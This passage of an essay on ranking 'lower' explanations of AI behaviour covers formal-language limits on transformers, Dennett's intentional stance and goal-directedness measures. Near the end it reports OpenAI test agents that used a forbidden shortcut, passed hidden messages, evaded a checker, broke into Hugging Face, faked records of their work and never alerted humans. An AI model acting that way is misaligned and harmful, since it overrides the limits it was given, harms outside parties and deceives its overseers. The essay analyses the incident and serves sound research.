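The large circle separates 14 from 24, which the small circles alone can't do. The large circle is somewhat imprecise, and Goodfire suspects that the small ones help separate neighboring numbers such as 16 and 17. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model's answer changed to a different month. But they had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, so they consider their account incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found related representations in three mid-sized models and proposed that the models add by manipulating them.

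Many people would answer the question about August by reciting the months and counting on their fingers. Llama's method is less human-like, but it doesn't seem lower. Llama uses the same machinery for ordinary sums and for days of the week, and turning a calendar question into arithmetic seems, if anything, more abstract than reciting a list.

### The case for a human yardstick

Comparing models with people still has some value. We learned words such as "reasoning" and "memory" from human cases, and they may not fit a process that is different enough from those cases. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's suggestion of treating human categories such as memory as templates for a search. A researcher looks for something like human memory in a model, finds something that partly fits, and revises the category. These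 revisions may eventually produce a set of categories designed for machines.

This seems right, but it doesn't answer every critic. Many linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition deny that language models have real syntactic competence, because they regard the models as statistical predictors without internal knowledge of hierarchical rules. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, and point to growing evidence that models do represent hierarchical syntax internally. A linguist could reply that the aim is to explain how people use language, so a mechanism that differs from the human one is a poor explanation however well it works. Likeness to humans is the correct measure for that purpose, but a network can be a poor model of people and still use a sophisticated process of its own.

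Fitzpatrick objects to a standing preference for less human explanations in animal research. The objection also applies to artificial systems, where a critic who accepts the previous point might still favor such explanations to offset anthropomorphism. Millière and Rathkopf likewise warn against "fighting one bias by entrenching another".

A network trained on human text might learn processes like human thought, because people produced the text by thinking and learning similar processes might be the best way to predict it. But training selects only for accurate predictions, so the network could instead learn a different mechanism that predicts the text well. Either could produce human-sounding output, so researchers need other evidence to tell which one a model uses for a given task, such as the effect of changing its internal state.

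For addition, that evidence favors the less human explanation, at least when a model answers without writing out its steps. Human text contains many instructions for carrying the 1, and Haiku learned to repeat them, but it calculated the sum another way.

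## Can formal classes of computation supply a scale?

Computer scientists sort problems by the weakest kind of machine that can solve them, and can often prove that no weaker kind could. This suggests that a process is lower if a weaker machine could run it. Unlike description length, this ranking doesn't depend on the choice of programming language.

### Three small languages

In this theory, a language is a set of strings with no meanings attached. A machine recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky arranged languages in a hierarchy, and three small examples show its main steps:

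- **(ab)ⁿ** contains ab, abab, ababab and so on. A finite-state machine can recognize it. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, and here it only has to keep track of which letter should come next.
- **aⁿbⁿ** contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Recognizing it takes a machine with a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can remove only the top one. The machine adds a mark for every a and removes one for every b.
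- **aⁿbⁿcⁿ** contains abc, aabbcc and so on. A single stack is no longer enough, because matching the b's empties it and leaves nothing to compare with the c's. A machine that can reread and rewrite a tape can do the task.

A finite-state machine can't recognize aⁿbⁿ because it has only finitely many states. While reading a long enough run of a's, it must return to a state it has already been in, perhaps after 40 a's and again after 70. From then on it responds to the same input in the same way, so if it accepts 40 a's followed by 40 b's, it also wrongly accepts 70 a's followed by 40 b's.

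Chomsky's names for these three levels are regular, context-free and context-sensitive. Turing machines are at the top. They have an unlimited tape and can compute anything that is computable. Each kind of machine can do everything the weaker kinds can. Morgan's argument depends on anything with the higher faculty also having the lower one, which is always true of these machines.

### Monkeys, birds and shortcuts

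In 2004 Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser used the hierarchy to compare college students with cotton-top tamarin monkeys. They played sequences of syllables in which a woman spoke the a's and a man spoke the b's. The students learned both (ab)ⁿ and aⁿbⁿ. The monkeys reacted to violations of (ab)ⁿ but not of aⁿbⁿ, and Fitch and Hauser concluded that the monkeys could not learn grammars above the finite-state level. *On recursion* points out that the experiment tested only computational power, although some commentators took it for a test of recursion.

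Critics noticed that the students might not have learned aⁿbⁿ either. A listener who expects only that women's syllables come before men's will accept aabb and reject abab, and a finite-state machine can follow that rule. Researchers can detect this shortcut only by testing strings with unequal numbers of each, such as aaabb. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) acknowledges that the 2004 experiment did not include any, though people rejected such strings in later studies. Listeners could also memorize aabb and aaabbb, which researchers can detect by testing longer strings.

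Starlings later passed both kinds of test. But a team working with zebra finches argued that each bird might be using a different finite-state shortcut, so that only the group average looked like mastery of aⁿbⁿ. Fitch and Friederici regard the question as open.

In *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot (2020) had 14 baboons follow a target around a touchscreen. The animals learned sequences that ran forward and then backward (ABC, CBA), but not sequences that repeated (ABC, ABC). A stack returns its contents in reverse order, so it suits the first pattern and not the second. If this result holds up, the boundary between finite-state and context-free grammars doesn't separate people from monkeys.

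In these disputes, researchers could use the hierarchy to identify which shortcuts to worry about and which strings would expose them, but it was no reason to think that an animal was more likely to be using a shortcut.

### Where neural networks fall

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from the different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. A network that had learned the right method should still work on the longer sequences, while one that had learned a shortcut would probably fail.

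Some of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. The researchers gave some of these a stack or a tape. They also tested transformers and LSTMs, a recurrent design that is better at counting. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer sequences for each design's best training run.

| Task (level) | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
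|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (regular) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first three tasks and 20% on sorting. The recurrent networks in the first three rows behave much as the hierarchy predicts, each succeeding up to the level its memory allows. Transformers don't fit this pattern, because they could sort but did little better than guessing at parity, a task two levels lower that a machine with two states can solve.

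Sorting is easy for a transformer because the symbols come from a small fixed set, so the network only has to count each one. Attention is good at this because a head that attends equally to every position computes an average, such as the fraction of symbols that are 3s. An average is nearly useless for parity. In a string of 500 binary digits, going from 250 ones to 251 moves the average from 0.500 to 0.502 but changes the answer from even to odd. A recurrent network avoids the problem by flipping its state whenever it reads a 1.

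### Counting layers instead of memory

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey, explain that the Chomsky hierarchy suits machines that move through a sequence step by step. A transformer processes all positions at once, in a fixed number of layers. They therefore recommend comparing it with logic circuits. (These are abstract networks of gates, not the circuits that researchers look for inside trained models.)

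Each gate in a logic circuit takes some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. Signals only move forward, so the depth of the circuit, its longest path from input to output, is the number of steps it needs when all possible gates work at once. Computer scientists group problems by how depth and the number of gates must grow with the length of the input. Two classes matter most here, and both allow only a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length:

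- **AC⁰** allows AND, OR and NOT gates.
- **TC⁰** also allows gates that check whether at least, or at most, a given number of inputs are 1.

Parity is outside AC⁰ but inside TC⁰. For 500 binary digits, a circuit can check separately whether the number of ones is 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 499, then output 1 if any check succeeds. This takes 751 gates in three layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately and the precision of its arithmetic, in bits per number, grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

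This boundary doesn't match Chomsky's levels. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is in TC⁰, since counting gates can recognize it. But suppose someone swaps five cups any number of times and asks where each one ended up. A finite-state machine can track the cups, because they have only 120 arrangements, yet most computer scientists believe the task is outside TC⁰. If they are right, a transformer that answers at once can't do it for arbitrarily long series of swaps.

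### More steps, more power

A transformer can escape this limit by writing a chain of thought. To find the parity of 1011, it can write the running answer after each digit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new symbol depends only on the previous answer and the next digit, so the text does the job of a recurrent network's internal state. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a slightly idealized transformer gains from this:

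| Written steps, for an input of *n* tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little working memory |
| About *n* | All finite-state tasks, but nothing above the context-sensitive level |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of *n* |

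Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, made the ranking much finer. They proved that once a transformer may write at least about *n* steps, even slightly faster growth in the number of steps lets it solve more problems. For example, it can solve strictly more problems with about *n*^1.01 steps than with about *n*.

Other kinds of extra computation help too. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) considers adding blank tokens to the input, which gives the transformer more positions to work in but no more layers. With enough blanks, an idealized transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰, but no others. If it also repeats a block of its layers about log *n* times, it can follow the cups. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that the class of such a looped model depends on whether its numerical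 precision grows with the length of the input. With constant precision, the model is limited to a counterpart of AC⁰ with more layers, while growing precision lets it reach the counterpart of TC⁰.

One set of trained parameters can therefore belong to several classes, depending on how much text a developer lets the model write. Millière and Rathkopf compare letting a model write out a chain of thought to giving a student pen and paper. A student who needs paper to multiply six-digit numbers doesn't gain a higher faculty by picking up a pencil, so a formal class may describe the test conditions as much as the system being tested.

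### Which tasks transformers actually learn

Parity is in TC⁰, but the transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained did not learn it. A narrower class, defined by the small programming language C-RASP, predicts such failures better. C-RASP programs can do little more than count earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. A C-RASP program for aⁿbⁿcⁿ checks that the three letters are equally common and that none comes too early. No C-RASP program can compute parity. C-RASP also can't solve the flip-flop task of reporting the most recently stored bit, though a two-state machine can.

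*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives a more everyday example, the question of whether a color is in a bag. If adding and removing the color strictly alternate, a program can answer by comparing the number of additions and removals. But if someone can remove a color that is already gone, counting is not enough, and the program has to find the last relevant action, which is the flip-flop task again.

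Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides whether any given finite-state language is in C-RASP. They then trained small transformers to track the states of 125 such languages on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. In the best runs, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in C-RASP and soon collapsed for the others. The difference between languages can be subtle. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and another of strings built from ab and aabb, but transformers could handle longer strings in only one of them. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes the same pattern in tasks that are all in TC⁰.

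This is closer to what Morgan's canon needs, because it concerns what training tends to produce. If a transformer gives the correct parity of short strings without writing any steps, it has probably learned something that will fail on longer ones, as Shaw and colleagues' networks did. An investigator can predict this failure before testing the longer strings. There is also a proof that transformers will generalize on tasks in C-RASP, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the proof assumes an idealized form of learning.

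However, C-RASP makes a strange psychological scale. Comparing the totals of three letters would rank lower than remembering a single bit, and hardly anyone would rank an animal's abilities that way. C-RASP measures what is easy for one design, and a different design, such as a recurrent network, can remember the bit easily.

### Finite machines and unused abilities

The classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but every real system is finite. Strictly speaking, a model that can read at most 256,000 tokens is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states, and so is a monkey. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that for any fixed maximum length, a weaker version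 of C-RASP can do whatever C-RASP does.

Fitch and Friederici reply that infinity is a useful simplification here, as it is in the mathematics of sound waves. A finite-state account of a finite system always exists, but it may be absurdly large. Suppose a machine has to check strings in which 20 letters of two kinds are followed by the same letters in reverse. A finite-state machine needs a separate state for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible first halves, while a stack only has to hold 20 letters. This is a good reason to describe the system as having a stack, but it ranks the two descriptions by length rather than by formal class.

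Arguments from size can also be weak when applied to AI. Fitch and Friederici give an English sentence in which 15 words separate the subject, "woman", from its verb, "seems". They cite an estimate that a child who learned such agreement from fixed-length runs of words would need to set over a billion parameters. That seems impossible for a child, but a billion parameters is small for a language model.

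A more serious problem is that the classes describe what an architecture could compute with the right parameters, not what a particular model does. Delétang and colleagues examined networks that had learned parity with a stack available, and found that they never stored anything on it. Like a parameter count, the class belongs to the whole model, so it can't help us choose between two explanations if the model could carry out both. It can only rule an explanation out. For example, anyone who claims that a transformer follows the cups through any number of swaps without writing anything down is probably wrong, even if the model does well on short series.

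Classifying the task instead doesn't determine which mechanism a system uses to perform it. Fitch and Friederici describe three ways to recognize aⁿbⁿ. A listener can count the a's and the b's and compare the totals, match each b with the most recent unmatched a, or match the first b with the first a, the second with the second, and so on. People seem to count unless training encourages them to match. Parity needs only two states, but a recurrent network that Delétang and colleagues examined used four because it also kept track of the last digit.

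An investigator could still rank the proposed mechanisms. Counting needs only a counter, matching the most recent letter needs a stack, and matching letters in order needs more flexible memory. Looking up a stored answer would always rank lowest, because a finite-state machine can hold any finite list. Critics of chatbots usually want lookup at the bottom, and parameter counts and description length don't reliably put it there. But this ranking also places memorizing the Manhattan phone book, another of Fitch and Friederici's examples, below checking that a short string has as many a's as b's. The lower rank doesn't make memorization a more likely result of training. Whether a network memorizes depends on its data and capacity, neither of which is part of the hierarchy.

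### A scale of control

Biologists have proposed a scale that classifies systems by their organization. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, distinguish five types of nervous system by how information moves through them:

- In a **decentralized** system, such as a hydra's nerve net, nearby cells coordinate with each other and there is no brain.
- A **centralized** system, such as a flatworm's, sends information from the senses through a brain to the muscles, mostly in one direction.
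- A **recurrent** system, such as an insect's, feeds later results back into earlier stages, which allows new kinds of working memory.
- A **laminated** system, found in vertebrates, runs several recurrent subsystems in parallel and can change how they interact.
- A **reflective** system, found in humans, can represent its own flow of control and alter it to suit the task.

Barron and colleagues think that each type of computational architecture first spread because it did existing jobs more efficiently, and only later made new abilities possible. They call the sequence cumulative but not progressive, because each type builds on earlier ones without being better. They describe the result as a tree with no place at the top for humans. They focus on animals but say that the concept of a computational architecture could apply to other systems.

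Barron, Halina and Klein later worked with two other researchers to test part of the scale on artificial networks (Voudouris, Barron and colleagues 2025, *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*). They trained one-directional, recurrent and laminated networks on artificial grammars, controlling for size and resources. Recurrent networks could process kinds of input that one-directional networks could not, and they did better on the most complex grammars, though they were harder to train. Lamination brought no advantage. These results are some evidence for the step from one-directional to recurrent networks in artificial systems, at least on this kind of task.

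To use the scale for AI, researchers would need to define its levels without reference to brains. They would also have to decide what counts as part of the system. A transformer that answers at once sends information in one direction through its layers, but the system is recurrent if it includes the text the transformer writes. A program that lets a model write and revise its own instructions might count as reflective.

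The scale would also need a new argument for its order. In animals, each type of organization depends on what came before, but engineers can add and remove parts as they like. Recurrent networks were the standard way to process language until engineers dropped recurrence in transformers, partly because a network that processes all positions at once trains faster. Chains of thought then brought back a kind of recurrence. So even if a system has a later type of organization, we can't infer which earlier types it has.

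Like the formal classes, this scale ranks whole systems, but it could sometimes distinguish between two explanations of one answer. When a model writes out an addition and carries the 1, it may be using the written digits, or it may have already computed the sum in its layers and be writing steps it doesn't use. Only the first explanation involves a loop through the text. A researcher can change a written digit and see whether the answer changes.

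## Is it simpler to attribute beliefs and goals or to describe the mechanism?

Someone who knows chess but nothing about computers can often predict a chess program's next move. If the program's queen is under attack and has only one safe square, the program will probably move it there. In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an investigator predicts the computer's behavior from its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the investigator reads the program and assumes the machine runs it correctly. From the intentional stance, the investigator treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then asks what such a player would do.

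Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds a risk of error each time. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine is faulty, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. The design stance is of limited use for a neural network, because engineers design the architecture and the training but not the method the network learns. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at the game of go" fits on one line.

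If the lower explanation is the most economical description that still predicts the behavior, then "the system wants to win" is the lower explanation here, though most people who invoke Morgan's canon would call it the higher one.

### From alarm calls to real patterns

In a 1983 paper on animal behavior, Dennett discussed vervet monkeys, which give a particular call when they see a leopard. Other vervets run into the trees when they hear it. A strict follower of the canon would say that the leopard makes the monkey anxious and the anxiety makes it call. A higher explanation is that the monkey wants the others to run into the trees, and a still higher one is that it wants them to believe there is a leopard.

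Dennett reported that a lone male vervet with no others in earshot climbs a tree silently when he sees a leopard. This counts against the explanation that vervets call out of anxiety, but a defender can add a switch that blocks the call when no other monkey is near. Dennett accepted that someone can always save a mechanical story this way. But each addition makes the story longer, and he no longer found it interesting that such a story is possible in principle.

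He generalized the idea in "Real Patterns" (1991). A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found it. He illustrated this with a picture of 900 dots that form five black squares in a row, with some dots randomly changed. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, someone who starts from "five black squares" needs only about 73 more bits to specify the errors. If a quarter are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits to specify, and if half are wrong, the description saves nothing and no pattern is left.

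An investigator can also leave out the errors and accept some wrong predictions. Dennett imagined a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. Someone could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rules, but this would take an enormous amount of calculation. Treating the computer as a chess player would give quick predictions that were usually right.

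For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in its behavior. This criterion makes attributing them fairly easy to justify, but it leaves out part of what Morgan wanted to know. Two programs might play identical chess, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up moves in a gigantic table, and under the intentional stance both have the same beliefs and goals. A short theory can describe a very complicated mechanism. Whether the mental description is shorter at all depends on whether "want" and "believe" count as primitives.

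### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it lists its reactions to inputs, and an agent if the best description gives a goal that it pursues. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible tables of reactions. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the four balloons, apart from occasional wrong moves. They averaged over all possible devices and, separately, all possible agents. This penalizes a flexible hypothesis, because it spreads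 its probability over many behaviors that did not happen.

The table gives −ln *P* for several paths, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took a long detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the path is *e*^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent hypothesis, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.9%. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. Neither description predicts that path well, but the method has no third option.

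The result depends heavily on what counts as an agent. On one path, the triangle seemed to change its goal partway. The device hypothesis (64.49) beat an agent with a fixed goal (92.14) but lost to an agent that could switch goals (30.30). On another path, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device hypothesis won easily. Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but they never tested this because the only kind of goal they allowed was reaching a balloon.

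The agent hypothesis also isn't penalized for the computation needed to plan the shortest route. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we penalize devices for their running time, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. That might work, but we can't tell from the behavior that two is the right factor.

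Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Describing its mechanism ("if it's too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), so simplicity doesn't favor either description. The choice is easier for a falling stone, because Newton's laws predict its path directly, while anyone who says that it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola.

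### How much does a goal help prediction?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance someone could predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. They express the goal as a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a number. The model of a goal-seeker chooses action *a* with probability

*P*_β(*a*) = *e*^(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(β*U*(*a*′))

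where the sum runs over all the available actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a larger β means that the system pursues the goal more reliably. For a single choice among *n* actions, the goal-directedness of the system is

*G* = max over β of the average of [ln *P*_β(*a*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, one side has cheese, and the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Let *U* be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which makes the predicted probability of going to the cheese 0.8. The average of ln *P*_β is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, while a uniform guess gives ln ½, or −0.69. *G* is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

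This score compares a goal's usefulness with chance, not with a rival explanation. A mouse whose reflexes turned it toward the smell of cheese would also score 0.69, so the score doesn't show whether the mouse plans. Orseau and colleagues' method at least compares the goal with a table of reactions.

MacDermott and colleagues also scored the behavior of simulated agents on a small grid with a cliff and gusts of wind. The scores fell as the agents' moves became more random. They also fell when the goal area was larger and easier to reach, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

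How goal-directed a system appears depends heavily on which outcomes the goal can be about. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, because one can always invent a goal of doing exactly that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. An investigator would have to look at effects beyond the system's own output, such as whether a content recommender changes its users' preferences. If the investigator chooses the wrong effects, the score may be low even though the system has a goal.

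### A goal or a mistake?

Both methods assume that a system makes simple mistakes, such as an occasional random move, but real mistakes can be systematic. Suppose a beginner at chess keeps losing her queen. Most people would say that she wants to win but overlooks attacks from a distance. Her moves would also fit the explanation that she wants to play exactly those moves and never makes a mistake, or that she has no goals and plays by a fixed rule.

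Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity alone can't pick out the right account. They describe an account as a pair, a planner *p* and a reward *R* (the goal), which together produce the behavior π. If *K* is the length of the shortest program, then for some fixed numbers of bits *c* and *c*′:

- *K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) − *c* for every pair, because anyone who has the planner and the goal can compute the behavior from them.
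- *K*(*p*₀, 0) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*′ for the account with no goal, because the planner *p*₀ simply contains the behavior.

No account can therefore be much simpler than the one with no goal, or than the one in which the player is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. The account that most people believe also has to specify which of her moves serve her goals and which are mistakes, so it will probably be longer than either. Every pair of a planner and a goal also has an opposite that is about equally simple. If one account says that the player wants to win, the opposite says that she wants to lose, but that her planner chooses the moves her ordinary planning would choose for someone who wanted to win.

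More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that we know what the player would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions that we can't get from behavior alone, such as assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this kind of argument proves too much, because it could also show that simplicity can't separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, yet physicists seem to separate them well enough. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that the problem is special to minds. But physicists may also rely on assumptions besides overall simplicity, in which case their success doesn't refute the proof.

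Another way to exclude contrived goals is to allow only goals about outcomes, such as getting the cheese, and not goals about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues do this, and mention penalizing complex goals as an alternative. Their restriction is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. It also doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the full score of 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because the best-fitting β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.

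A chatbot that agrees with a user's false statement may aim at the truth but make a systematic mistake when users sound confident, or it may aim to please. We can't choose between these explanations just by comparing their lengths. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who could reverse engineer a network's algorithm might be able to infer what its goals are about, but they think this work is at an early stage.

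### Does the mechanism make mental terms redundant?

Critics of chatbots often argue that since a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token, we don't need beliefs or goals to explain what it does. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, anyone who argues this way has to show that the mechanistic explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the mechanistic explanation is better.

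Critics who think a mechanistic description makes beliefs and goals redundant have to show that the two descriptions compete and that the mechanistic one wins because it is simpler. The first claim is hard to show because the descriptions may belong to different levels, like a cash register's transistors and its adding. Critics must either accept that neurons make a person's beliefs redundant too or explain why machines are different. The second claim is also hard to show. Positing fewer entities favors an explanation only if the alternatives are otherwise equally good, but "it multiplies matrices" fits any output, so it doesn't help us predict which tasks a model will fail.

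Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts away an object, Anne moves it while Sally is out, and the model has to predict where Sally will look for it. A model that passes because it can reason about beliefs in general should also pass other tests of that ability, while one that passes by superficial pattern matching should fail when the story changes slightly. These explanations do compete, so Morgan's canon could apply to them.

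*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) gives a similar reply but allows that the mechanism sometimes matters. People with aphantasia, about 4% of the population, report little or no mental imagery, yet they can still tell whether one object is a rotated version of another, a task that most people do with imagery. We don't conclude that they have a different kind of imagery, because "imagery" implies a particular way of doing the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and suggests that belief and desire are shallower, meaning that they depend less on how a system works. A language model's mechanism could therefore rule out deep states such as nausea without ruling out belief.

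Shevlin takes another redundancy argument more seriously. Language models learn from text in which people constantly mention their feelings, so we would expect a model to say that it is happy whether or not it has any. This explanation of the model's reports competes with the explanation that it is reporting a real state. Models also say things about themselves that are plainly false. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine, the model told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

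The argument is a good reason not to use such self-reports as evidence, but it doesn't explain why we can often predict a chatbot by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Perhaps the chatbot only combines familiar patterns of human behavior. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, whose personalities kept changing, but less so for assistants that keep a stable character while they search the web and use other programs.

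### The dispute over OpenAI's agents

These questions came up in a public argument in late August 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of how AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. His account drew on reports by OpenAI and by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents, all running the same model, a security test. Each had to obtain a secret code by exploiting a specified flaw in a program, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Some agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages. Within hours, one had worked out how to calculate the codes without using the flaws. The instructions forbade this, and the agents' messages referred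 to a checker that might catch them. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the code was correct, so they could have passed without the attack.

Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations" and wrote that they became giddy with excitement, sacrificed themselves and died. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called this account "dangerously misleading" in a post that *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints at length. Seth objected that agents don't feel, assume or want anything, but follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". In his view, Patel's wording distracts from OpenAI's lax security, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights.

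Models that aren't conscious could still have goals in Dennett's sense, and the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments on this point. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Even if he is right, that counts against using the words "giddy" and "died", but not against saying "they were trying to find out how the test was scored".

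The comparison with water has the same weakness as "it multiplies matrices", since it would fit equally well if the agents had stopped as soon as they had the codes. The language of computer security is far more informative. Venkatesh Rao summarizes the skeptics' view that the incident was an ordinary failure caused by poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer to describe it in the style of a crash report. An engineer who knew about the shared store and the exposed credentials could have predicted how agents might get out and what would stop them. But these facts don't explain why agents that already had the codes kept working for days, or why they attacked Hugging Face.

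Attributing a goal and two beliefs to the agents helps explain what they did. They were trying to pass without being caught, and they believed that a checker would examine their work and that Hugging Face might hold information about it. The first belief was false, and apparently so was the second. Someone predicting the agents' behavior from how the grader really worked would have expected them to stop early. The beliefs also help explain why some agents faked records of their work to make it look as if they had used the intended flaw.

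Patel defended the wording on these grounds, replying that the behavior is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is true, or nearly true, of the goal and the beliefs, but less convincing for the excitement. The agents did write excited messages, but a model trained on human text might write them without being excited, as Shevlin's argument about self-reports suggests.

"Sacrifice" falls somewhere in between. Some agents let the grader run on their own work while hidden programs reported its behavior to the other agents. They may have been willing to give up a real chance of passing, or they may have judged their attempts hopeless. Patel quotes one agent that had most of its budget left but wondered whether its chances were already near zero. An investigator could check whether agents with better prospects volunteered less often. Calling the behavior "sacrifice" would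 then involve a prediction that could turn out to be false.

Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, invokes the intentional stance and argues more broadly that treating AI systems as human-like is the better way to predict them. He argues that this explains the cooperation, the hierarchy and the occasional refusals without a separate theory for each. He also responds to the worry about blame by arguing that if overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would still have been responsible, and nobody would have to deny that interns have minds to hold it responsible. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, quotes Shevlin's warning that too little anthropomorphism is also dangerous, because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are.

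But treating the agents as human-like also led to a wrong prediction. Before the reports came out, Patel doubted that so many AI agents could sustain a conspiracy without some of them informing on the rest. In a group of 1,200 people, someone probably would have. Many agents noted that what they were doing was unethical, yet the METR and Redwood investigators found none that tried to alert a human. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung gives another example of this error, inferring that an AI wouldn't go to such lengths for a stupid test because a person wouldn't. The narrower claim that the agents wanted to pass and feared a checker doesn't lead to either mistake.

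## Which solution is lower when a network first memorizes and then generalizes?

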